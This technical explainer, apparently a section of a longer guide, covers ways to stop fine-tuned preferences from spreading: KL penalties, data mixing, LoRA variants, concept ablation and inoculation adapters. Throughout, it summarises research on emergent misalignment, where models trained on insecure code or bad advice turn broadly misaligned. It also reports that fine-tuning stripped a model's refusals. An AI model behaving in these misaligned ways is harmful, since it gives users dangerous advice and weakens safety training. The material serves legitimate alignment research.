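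Two experiments show that an instruction may not work if it only asks for something related to the behaviour. In the divisor setting, Wichers and colleagues tried instructions that told the model to praise the user. The trained model praised users less but still agreed with their wrong answers. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 produce lists of numbers under instructions to love owls, then trained another copy on about 30,000 of these lists. The share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Instructions that mentioned owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. An instruction to hate owls also worked, and Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give the word "owl" more weight rather than to like the animal. If goblins spread in a similar way, the instruction would have needed to name them.

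The styles experiment suggests the opposite, because asking for playfulness there also prevented the model from learning empathy. If the Nerdy prompt already produced many more mentions of goblins before the rewards began, it should have given some protection. OpenAI did not publish absolute rates that would settle this.

In the controlled study by Zhao and colleagues, the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt didn't ask for goblins either, yet it kept them largely confined. That confinement must have come from conditionalisation, so the lack of a request for creatures can't by itself explain why OpenAI's model behaved differently. The model may have differed because goblins had already entered its default behaviour, as suggested earlier.

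A direct test would start with a model that already mentions goblins occasionally and train two copies on the same goblin-filled answers, both under the Nerdy prompt. One copy's prompt would include an extra sentence asking for creature metaphors. If the inference is right, that copy should mention goblins less often than the other once the whole prompt is removed.

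## KL penalties and data mixing to stay close to the starting model

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the loss. A developer can also add a second term to the loss that keeps the model close to the starting model on prompts where its behaviour should stay the same. A *KL penalty* grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. *Data mixing*, or interleaving, trains the model on ordinary examples together with the preference data.

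### The two losses

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and let p₀(y | x) be the starting model's probability for the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The two losses are then

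penalised loss = preference loss + λ × average of KL(p₀ ‖ p) over the guard prompts

mixed loss = preference loss + μ × average of −ln p(y | x) over the mixed-in examples

The developer applies the penalty on guard prompts. For the coding assistant, these might include requests to encrypt records and questions about JavaScript. The preference loss can come from SFT, DPO or RL. The constants λ and μ set the strength of the second term, though developers who mix data usually control μ indirectly by choosing how many examples to add.

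The two losses nearly coincide when the mixed-in answers are samples from the starting model. The average mixing loss on a prompt is then

−Σ p₀(y | x) ln p(y | x) = KL(p₀ ‖ p) + H(p₀)

where H(p₀) is the entropy of the starting model's answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use the same identity to describe SFT in general. Training cannot change H(p₀), so on average both losses pull the model in the same direction with the same force. Mixing is noisier, because each example contains only the words that the starting model happened to write, while the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word.

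The two losses differ when the mixed-in answers come from a source other than the starting model. A KL penalty on encryption requests keeps the assistant's advice as it was, whereas mixing in another model's encryption answers also teaches that model's style, opinions and errors. But mixing can correct the starting model's mistakes, which the penalty can't do.

The penalty's effect also depends on the direction of the divergence. RL systems commonly penalise KL(p ‖ p₀), which averages over the answers that the model in training gives. This penalises the model more heavily for starting to give answers that the starting model almost never gave, such as text in a cipher it invented, while KL(p₀ ‖ p) penalises it more heavily for no longer giving answers it used to give.

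### What the penalty costs at each quality gap

The log-odds model shows why the choice of guard prompts matters so much. The table gives the KL divergence per decision, in nats, when training adds 2 to the preference *a* everywhere, as before.

| Rival's lead | Rate for the favoured option, before and after | KL(p ‖ p₀) | KL(p₀ ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% to 88% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1 unit | 27% to 73% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
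| 2 units | 12% to 50% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 units | 1.8% to 11.9% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 6 units | 0.2% to 1.8% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The wanted change at equal quality produces a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, while the unwanted change at a lead of 4 units produces only 0.13. A penalty applied evenly to all requests therefore discourages the wanted change about two and a half times as much, or six times as much with the divergence in the other direction. The imbalance is worse early in training, when the shift is small. The divergence is then roughly p₀(1 − p₀) times half the square of the shift, and p₀(1 − p₀) is 14 times larger at a tie than at a lead of 4 units.

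KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities move, regardless of how harmful the change is. If a bad recommendation goes from very rare to fairly rare, the divergence barely increases, even if that recommendation is the worst mistake the assistant makes.

On in-scope requests, the penalty directly opposes the preference. Suppose every sample answer uses the standard library and the developer applies a KL(p₀ ‖ p) penalty to the same requests. The total loss is lowest at

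p = (1 + λp₀) / (1 + λ)

Without the penalty, p would rise to 1, so the fraction of the change retained is 1 / (1 + λ). A penalty weight λ of 0.1 retains 91% of the change, and a weight of 1 retains half.

Outside the scope, no preference loss opposes the penalty, which is lowest at p = p₀ for any λ. The two terms conflict only to the extent that the model can't tell requests inside the scope from requests outside it, so the penalty should be applied to prompts outside the scope. Each of these guard prompts works like a counterexample whose answer comes from the starting model. The penalty also preserves the starting model's mistakes. If that model recommended the standard library for 1.8% of encryption requests, the penalty holds the rate near 1.8%.

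### A penalty on the training prompts themselves

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty computed on the customer's own training data, the less favourable choice of data. They chose it because they wanted a safeguard that a company could apply to every customer's fine-tuning run without knowing the run's purpose. Most of their experiments concern bad behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers, then counted harmful answers to new questions on the same subject and misaligned answers to general questions.

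| Penalty weight λ | Bad code on coding questions | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.6% | 4.0% | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| 0.03 | 50.2% | 0.5% | 52.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.1 | 25.7% | 0.4% | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% |

The second and third columns are for models trained on insecure code, and the last two for models trained on bad medical advice. For code, a weight of 0.03 removed most of the spill-over and almost none of the narrow behaviour. For medicine, the same weight only halved the spill-over. Reducing the medical spill-over to 1.6% required a weight of 0.1, which retained 69% of the narrow behaviour for medicine but only 47% for code. A weight that works well for one dataset can therefore work poorly for another. Each figure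 comes from a single training run.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried the penalty on harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With a penalty weight of 0.1, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The model still learned to answer questions in Faroese with the penalty. Its accuracy rose from zero to 44.6%, compared with 41.6% without the penalty.

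The swapped symbols require the model to give answers that had almost no probability under the starting model. Raising an answer's probability from 0.1% to 88% produces a KL(p ‖ p₀) of 5.7 nats, 17 times that of the coding assistant's change at equal quality. A moderate preference between two options that the starting model already uses should be much easier to keep. The Faroese result makes this less certain, though, because the starting model scored zero there too. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hinder realistic tasks.

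The penalty also slowed RL. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 66% of school maths problems correctly before training and 91% after ordinary RL. It reached 88% with a penalty weight of 0.1, 78% with a weight of 0.3 and 61% with a weight of 1.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow behaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues applied the penalty to other subjects instead. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, to learn whether training can confine a behaviour to one subject and why it usually does not.

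Training a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice led it to give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers first mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. They had to dilute the bad advice by a factor of 12 to eliminate the misalignment, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

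The KL penalty worked much better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a question with the same structure on another subject, such as finance, along with a good answer and a bad one. During training, the researchers penalised the KL divergence from the starting model on a mixture of these good and bad answers. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general ones.

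Measuring the divergence on bad financial answers is useful because the starting model gives them a low probability. If training on bad medical advice also makes bad financial advice more likely, the change will appear in those answers. The coding assistant's developer could similarly write two answers to each encryption request, one with a package and one with a home-made cipher, and apply the penalty to both. The developer would then see a growing preference for the cipher before the model was likely to produce one in a sample.

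### Why training prefers the general solution

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow model with a generally misaligned one. They repeated the comparison with three kinds of small trainable additions to a frozen model and got consistent results.

They measured efficiency by scaling the trained weights up and down and recording the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller weights, and it still fitted the data better when they scaled each solution to its best size. They measured stability by adding random noise at right angles to the trained weights, and the narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level.

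Surprisingly, a model trained to be bad at everything fits bad medical advice better than a model trained on that advice alone. This may be because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, though this explanation has not been tested. A question about jaw pain, for example, might be medical or dental, and any uncertainty lowers the probability that the narrow model assigns to the bad answer. The general model gives bad answers in either case, so this uncertainty does not affect it.

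If this is right, the pressure to generalise should be weaker for an ordinary preference. Suppose a narrow rule misses one in-scope request in twenty and falls back on the starting model's behaviour there. If the starting model gave the trained answer a probability of 0.1%, as it might for harmful advice, these misses would add about 0.35 nats to the average loss. If it gave the answer 50%, as the coding assistant's starting model does when the options are equal, they would add only 0.035 nats. Nobody has compared narrow and general solutions for a preference like the coding assistant's.

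The general solution also diverged about twice as far from the starting model, measured by KL, as the narrow one did, on medical questions as well as general ones. This may be why Kaczér and colleagues could reduce spill-over with a KL penalty computed only on the training data. If the general solution diverges more even on in-scope prompts, a light penalty on those prompts discourages that solution before it discourages the narrow behaviour.

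### What happens when the penalty ends

Soligo and colleagues took the narrow model, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The model returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned again. The general solution had fitted the data better throughout, and only the penalty had kept the model away from it. The researchers also added the penalty when training a model that was already generally misaligned, and it eventually learned the narrow solution.

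A model can therefore lose a learned scope in later training. If the coding assistant's developer trains the preference with a penalty, then trains on new standard-library examples without one, the preference may spread again. The same could happen if the assistant's answers enter the training data for a later model, as the goblin metaphors did at OpenAI. The developer should keep the penalty, or equivalent mixed-in examples, in every stage whose data contain the preference, and repeat the spill-over and clear-loss tests after each stage. The experiment did not test later training on unrelated data, which might leave the scope intact because it does not directly train the preference.

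A weak penalty can also give a false impression of success. Some models trained with weaker penalties gave misaligned answers only after the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. Models trained with stronger penalties gave no misaligned answers even after scaling. A developer with access to the weights can run a similar test by multiplying the trained change by 1.5 or 2 and rerunning the clear-loss prompts. If the rate of bad recommendations rises sharply, the training has probably suppressed the spread of the preference without removing it.

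### KL divergence as a warning of forgetting

A developer can't list every behaviour that preference training might disturb, so a single number that predicts the damage would be useful. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes one for forgetting, the loss of skills that a model had before fine-tuning. The researchers used only harmless tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested the models on unrelated skills after each run. SFT typically improved the new skill but weakened old ones, while RL reached similar scores on the new task and left the old skills nearly unchanged.

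To find out why, they used a training setup small enough to run many times. They first taught a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many ways of answering were equally right. Similarly, a request to the coding assistant usually has many acceptable solutions within the standard library.

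How much the network forgot of the clothing task depended almost entirely on KL(p₀ ‖ p), measured on the new digit task. One curve fitted the results from both SFT and RL and explained 96% of the variation. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%, and the change in internal activity at most 55%. For the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

The choice of training answers mattered more than the training method. When the researchers used SFT to train the model on the correct labels closest to what it would already have answered, it forgot even less than with RL. They argue that RL usually forgets less because it trains on the model's own current answers.

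They also prove that if a model samples its own answers and keeps only the acceptable ones, the kept answers follow the distribution closest to the starting model, in KL(p ‖ p₀), among those that always give an acceptable answer. Suppose the coding assistant's developer samples the starting model's answers to everyday requests and keeps the correct ones that use the standard library. If half of the samples qualify, the smallest possible KL divergence for a model that always gives such answers is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Training on answers written by a different model would increase the divergence, because it would also change the assistant's style.

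### Replies to *RL's Razor*

Chen and colleagues independently found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, SFT raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. RL raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. But they report that the link between forgetting and KL divergence from the starting model did not always hold in their experiments.

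Removing the KL penalty from RL altogether hardly changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. The protection against forgetting came mainly from training on the model's current answers. SFT on answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, while SFT that drew new samples at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. Developers who train on a model's own answers should therefore resample them as training proceeds.

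*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes another check, on models that had to learn new facts. On one dataset, KL divergence had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting. On a second dataset, about biomedicine, KL divergence was often negatively correlated with the loss of instruction-following. Each correlation rests on only six models, so the study weakens the case for a general law without refuting it.

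*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a reason why the measure might fail. A penalty on the current task's prompts can prevent forgetting only when the new data are sufficiently close to the old. A divergence measured on the old task's own prompts does give a guarantee:

change in average score ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens (words or parts of words), and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task.

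For a single yes-or-no decision, B and H are both 1. In the log-odds example, D is 0.07 for encryption-like requests where the rival leads by 4 units, so the bound allows the clear-loss rate to rise by up to 19 points, though it rises by only 10. To guarantee a rise of no more than 1 point, D would have to be below 0.0002 nats. The requirement is far stricter for answers of hundreds of tokens, so the bound is more useful as a reason to choose the right guard prompts than as a target for D.

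For the coding assistant, the divergence on in-scope prompts is still worth recording, since this takes little effort and a sudden increase suggests that something has gone wrong. But low divergence on requests about dates and files does not show that the advice on encryption is unchanged.

### What mixing does to the traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined a less visible kind of spill-over in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They gave the same unrelated web text to a fine-tuned model and its starting version and recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They then subtracted the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The average difference over the first few words revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned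 model's activations as it answered unrelated prompts, the model produced text much like its fine-tuning data.

An AI agent used these differences to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models. It identified the broad purpose 91% of the time with up to five exchanges with the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had fifty exchanges but no access to the differences. The first agent identified one model's fondness for cats, acquired by training on lists of numbers, from the differences alone.

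Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, a model can reduce its loss by always pushing its output towards that theme. Removing the push made the models fit their training data worse, but two of the three fit ordinary web text better. A coding assistant trained only on standard-library answers could reduce its loss the same way, and a constant push towards the standard library would amount to raising *a* for every request.

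Mixing in unrelated data penalizes a constant push. The researchers tested this on small models trained on 40,000 documents that asserted false facts, for example about baking cakes. Adding one web page for every ten documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, though the drop was large only for Llama 3.2 1B.

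Mixing in unrelated chat data worked less well for models trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine and sport. It reduced the traces but did not remove them, and the agent still did better than the one that had fifty exchanges but no access to the differences. The models remained misaligned, and the subject of the bad advice affected the misalignment rate far more than mixing did. Breaking up a shared theme with unrelated data evidently does not teach a model when to stop applying a behaviour.

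### Why studies of mixing disagree

Kaczér and colleagues found mixing much more effective. They added one ordinary conversation for every twenty harmful examples and spread these conversations through the training. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 4.4% for models trained on bad medical advice and from 25.3% to 2.3% for those trained on bad legal advice. The models still gave bad advice on the original subject about as often as without the added conversations. By contrast, the models of Soligo and colleagues stayed misaligned even with five good examples for every bad one.

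The experiments differed in the models, the mixed-in data and the amount of misalignment before mixing. Model size also seems to matter, because mixing in 5% of such data was less effective in Qwen2.5-32B, where the misalignment rate after medical training fell only from 35.4% to 11.3%.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigates the wider disagreement in both sizes of Qwen2.5. No single property of the mixed-in data explains it. Much of it comes from the test. The standard questions about emergent misalignment are short, and lengthening them substantially changes the measured rate, so a mixture that looks successful on one-line questions may look worse or better on long ones. The study also identifies a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a set of examples will prevent misalignment. Rewriting harmless examples to fall in this region substantially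 reduced misalignment in both models.

This matters for the coding assistant because its users often paste whole files before asking a question. The developer should include bare requests and requests with several hundred lines of code in every test set, and report the results for each separately. It is not known whether length affects the measured spill-over of ordinary preferences in the same way.

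### Choosing the prompts

The best guard prompts are outside the scope but close to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives a way to find them. The researchers compared the starting model's activations at the end of each training and test prompt, and found that similarity to the average training prompt predicted how much misalignment would appear. Before any preference training, the developer can use this measure to rank a large pool of ordinary requests by their similarity to the standard-library examples, then choose the closest ones that fall outside the scope. The evidence is again from bad behaviour, but it agrees with what Azarbal and colleagues found for harmless colour rules, where the categories closest to the change were the hardest to protect.

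Kaczér and colleagues select examples by the damage they reveal. They compute

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + a small constant)

for each candidate and mix in those with the highest scores. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out. With 5% of added data, selection reduced misaligned answers in the smaller model from 4.4% to 1.5% after medical training. In the larger model, it helped with medical advice but not with legal or security advice.

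The coding assistant's developer could adapt this by training a throwaway model on the preference data with no mitigation. The requests that need protecting are the out-of-scope ones where this model's loss rises most above the starting model's. This requires one extra training run, which the developer needs anyway to calculate retention.

A few prompts from more distant areas, such as general conversation and writing tasks, are still useful because they can reveal changes in style. The rule against reusing training prompts as test prompts also applies to guard prompts. The penalty directly protects those prompts, so a low spill-over rate on them is little evidence of a low rate on others.

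### Choosing the answers

The safest default is to mix in answers from the starting model. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in answers from a public dataset, the smaller model's replies became less coherent as the amount increased. The starting model's own answers to the same prompts did not have this effect. After the larger model was trained on insecure code mixed with the public answers, 6.4% of its replies to general questions were incoherent, compared with 0.1% when the same code was mixed with the model's own answers.

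Engineers should check the starting model's answers to clear-loss prompts and replace the wrong ones. Training on the corrected answers with ordinary loss is better than using a KL penalty, because the penalty would push the model to repeat the starting model's mistakes.

As with matched pairs, the mixed-in examples should differ from the preference data only in what determines the right answer. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the safe financial advice was much longer than the risky advice, a misleading difference. If all the coding assistant's mixed-in examples were long and had no system prompt, the model could learn to behave normally only for prompts like those. The fish-recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues illustrates this risk.

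### Choosing the amount

A developer could reasonably start by mixing in examples equal to 5% of the preference data, then try 20% and 50%. With 4,000 preference examples, that means 200, 800 and 2,000. These are the three largest of the four amounts that Kaczér and colleagues tested, and adding more data always reduced misalignment in their smaller model. If the mixed-in examples are the model's own answers to prompts outside the preference's scope, the main drawback of a larger share should be longer training.

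Penalty weights need a wider search, because a suitable value depends on how the developer computes the penalty and which parts of the model are trainable. Kaczér and colleagues settled on 0.1, while one of Soligo and colleagues' narrow models needed a weight of a million. The developer can start with a weight that has no visible effect and roughly triple it between runs, measuring retention, spill-over and the clear-loss rate after each one. The penalty also requires running the starting model on every guard prompt during training. With LoRA this takes little extra memory, because switching off the added weights recovers the starting model.

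If retention falls before the clear-loss rate does, changing the weight is unlikely to help. The guard prompts probably overlap with the scope, or the model can't yet tell the two kinds of request apart and needs matched counterexamples. Some loss may be unavoidable, since Azarbal and colleagues found a trade-off between learning the desired skill and preventing spill-over in all seven methods they compared.

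## Low-rank updates and what they do and do not confine

The techniques so far change the training data, the prompts or the loss. A developer can also restrict how training changes the weights, usually with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which several of the experiments above used. A LoRA update is small, but its effects may still be broad.

### The formula and the count

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are grids of weights. A layer with matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into Wx, and full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method that keeps W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

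output = Wx + BAx

Matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and matrix B expands them into a full-length output. For a matrix with n inputs and m outputs, LoRA trains r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. The table shows the count for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

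| Rank | Numbers trained | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 409,600 | 2.4% |
| 512 | 4,194,304 | 25% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

For GPT-3, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory use. On the four models tested, the method performed about as well as full fine-tuning or better, so even a very small update can teach a model a great deal.

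### A limit on how much, not on where

A low rank limits how much training can change a model. It does not limit which requests the change affects, and the rank-1 case shows why. A is then a single row v, B is a single column u, and the formula becomes

output = Wx + (v·x)u

The number v·x measures how strongly the input points in the direction v. The layer adds the direction u, scaled by that number, to its output. If adding u makes standard-library answers more likely, they become more likely for every request where v·x is positive. If v·x is about the same for all coding requests, the adapter raises the preference *a* everywhere.

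A rank-1 adapter could still stay within the scope, but it would need a v that responds to requests about dates and files and not to requests about encryption. Such a v may exist, but a training set of everyday requests does not favour it.

LoRA does let a developer confine a preference to certain projects. The update is a separate pair of matrices, so the developer can attach it for Python projects and leave it off elsewhere. JavaScript answers then come from the unchanged starting model. This doesn't help with the encryption request, which arrives in a Python project, where the update is attached.

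Experiments on bad behaviour confirm that one added direction can have broad effects. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied emergent misalignment by training rank-1 adapters in just nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They point out that each adapter amounts to one number multiplied by a fixed direction.

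*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* also describes a model trained with rank-32 adapters on every matrix. This model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. Subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers gave a direction for each of the 48 layers. The paper reports that adding these directions to the original chat model's activations was highly effective at making it misaligned, without changing its weights.

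A single direction may not capture everything an adapter does. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* describes misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct after LoRA training on one layer, but directions extracted from those adapters only partly reproduced the effect.

Low-rank training on harmless data can also change behavior that the data doesn't target. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, using rank-8 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 3.0% to 86.7%. The average harmfulness of its answers rose less, from 1.06 to 2.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, so many of the answers that weren't refusals were probably fairly harmless.

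In another test, Hsu and colleagues trained the same model on 100 harmful examples. The low rank gave no protection, since the model did not refuse 95.8% of harmful requests after training with rank-8 LoRA and 95.5% after full fine-tuning.

The damage from harmless data varies widely between experiments. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on five harmless datasets at ranks 16 and 64. On the four datasets with checkable answers, harmful responses generally increased over the first two passes through the data and then declined. Both 8-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they started. Some of the measured harm was spurious. A model trained on multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with single letters, and the automatic judge rated many of those replies unsafe.

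### FAR.AI's sweep over ranks

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed that an adapter's low rank might itself cause emergent misalignment. According to *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), a small adapter has little room to learn features specific to insecure code, so it can fit the data more easily by amplifying a malicious persona that the model already contains. If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because very low ranks can't learn much and very high ones come close to full fine-tuning.

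The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times at each rank. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. On average, misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell. FAR.AI takes this as support for its theory and warns that methods like LoRA may carry risks that ordinary training does not.

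The average has the predicted shape, but the data are too weak to establish the cause. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 independent answers from each model, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Other questions showed different patterns or almost no misalignment.

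Two features of the method could have contributed to the fall at high ranks. Models with a lower loss more often answered in code, and the judge tended to mark such answers as incoherent, which kept them from counting as misaligned. The researchers also stored the model at lower numerical precision above rank 192 to save memory, so the five highest ranks differ from the rest in precision as well as rank.

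Significant misalignment remained even at high ranks. FAR.AI acknowledges that its theory does not predict this if high-rank training is nearly unconstrained. But rank 512 may still be some way from full fine-tuning, which the researchers had too little memory to run. Without that comparison, the sweep can't show that LoRA is riskier than full fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 results also suggest that a very low rank can sometimes be enough to produce misalignment, though they used a different model and dataset.

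No comparable sweep exists for an ordinary preference. The developer can train at several ranks, such as 8, 32 and 128, and compare retention and the clear-loss rate.

### Safe LoRA

Some methods restrict the direction of the update as well as its size. *Safe LoRA* tries to keep the update within the directions that alignment training used. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one:

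V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

For an open model, these can be the published chat and base versions. After ordinary LoRA training, they compute a projection from V and apply it to the update:

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

new update = CBA

The method replaces a layer's original update with the projected one only where the two differ enough. It needs no extra data or training.

If V is square and invertible, the exact projection C leaves every update unchanged. The method can therefore restrict an update only if alignment training changed the matrix in a limited set of directions.

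The main experiments use a faster formula, VVᵀ divided by the size of V. It is not a true projection because it also rescales the update, shrinking it most in directions where alignment training changed the weights least. Part of its benefit may therefore come from weakening the update.

One result fits that reading. When Hsu and colleagues applied the formula to every layer of the model trained on 100 harmful examples, its general quality and safety scores returned almost exactly to their levels before training, as they would have if the adapter had been deleted.

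A mixed dataset gives better evidence that the method can be selective. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, then projected about 11% of the layers. Projection reduced the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 45.5% to 8.8%, while preserving about 95% of the improvement in summarising. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its layers.

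### O-LoRA

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, designed O-LoRA for models that learn several tasks in turn. Each task gets its own adapter, and the earlier adapters stay frozen. The loss for a new task includes the penalty

λ × sum over earlier adapters i of ‖BᵢᵀB‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. This is zero when the new adapter's output directions are at right angles to those of every earlier adapter. The aim is for new learning not to interfere with the old.

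An Alpaca-trained version of LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. After further training on a series of harmless text-classification tasks, it scored 23.3% with plain LoRA, roughly what guessing would achieve, and 33.6% with O-LoRA. LoRA's frozen weights therefore did not prevent severe forgetting, but the choice of update directions greatly reduced it.

The penalty restricts only what an adapter adds to a layer's output, not A, which determines how strongly the adapter responds to each input. The coding assistant's new adapter could still respond to encryption requests, and later layers could still turn its output into a recommendation for the standard library.

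### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning and preventative steering

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) prevents training from using directions that represent an unwanted concept. As *Inoculation Adapters* describes it, the developer first compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and breaks the difference into candidate directions. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out the directions that represent the concept.

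Training then starts again with those directions removed from the activations h at selected layers:

h becomes h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the chosen directions. Since the model can't use them, it has to fit the data some other way. The developer stops removing the directions once training ends.

In preventative steering, the developer adds a fixed direction during training that pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, then removes it when the model is in use. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to learn it, as with inoculation prompting.

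These methods need different things before training or projection can begin:

| Technique | What the developer needs | What that would mean for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Weights from before and after the training to be protected | The base and chat versions, whose difference covers all of chat training and not just the choice of tools |
| O-LoRA | A separate adapter for each skill to be protected | An adapter already trained to choose packages for encryption and large arrays |
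| CAFT | Directions that represent the unwanted concept | A direction for using the standard library where it is worse, distinct from the wanted preference |
| Preventative steering | A direction that produces the unwanted trait | The same direction, strong enough to make the starting model write its own ciphers |

No one has shown that a model represents the excessive preference separately from the wanted one. If both use the same direction, CAFT would also remove the wanted preference, and preventative steering would keep the model from learning most of it.

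### Inoculation adapters

An *inoculation adapter* uses a whole LoRA adapter in place of a prompt or a single direction. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach that adapter, keep it frozen, and train a new task adapter on the real data, which show both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Discard the first adapter and use only the task adapter.

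During the second step, each layer computes

output = Wx + B₀A₀x + BAx

where the frozen pair A₀ and B₀ carries the unwanted trait. Because the model already shows that trait, the task adapter has less reason to learn it. In most setups, attaching the frozen adapter did lower the loss at the start of task training. An instruction has to make the starting model show the trait, whereas an adapter only requires that training can teach it.

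*Inoculation Adapters* tests the method in nine setups covering five model families:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
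| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, base version | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

The unwanted trait is harmless in three of these: poetic style, capital letters and the cipher. These three are the closest to an ordinary preference, though in each the wanted and unwanted traits are easy to tell apart.

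In the last three setups, instructions could not reliably produce the unwanted trait. For example, the model could not use the cipher on request, which shifted each letter by an amount that depended on the letter's position in the word. The training answers were all in encoded French, and the models saw no unencoded French in training. Models trained with an inoculation adapter still learned to write ordinary French, without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher.

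#### Suppression against retention

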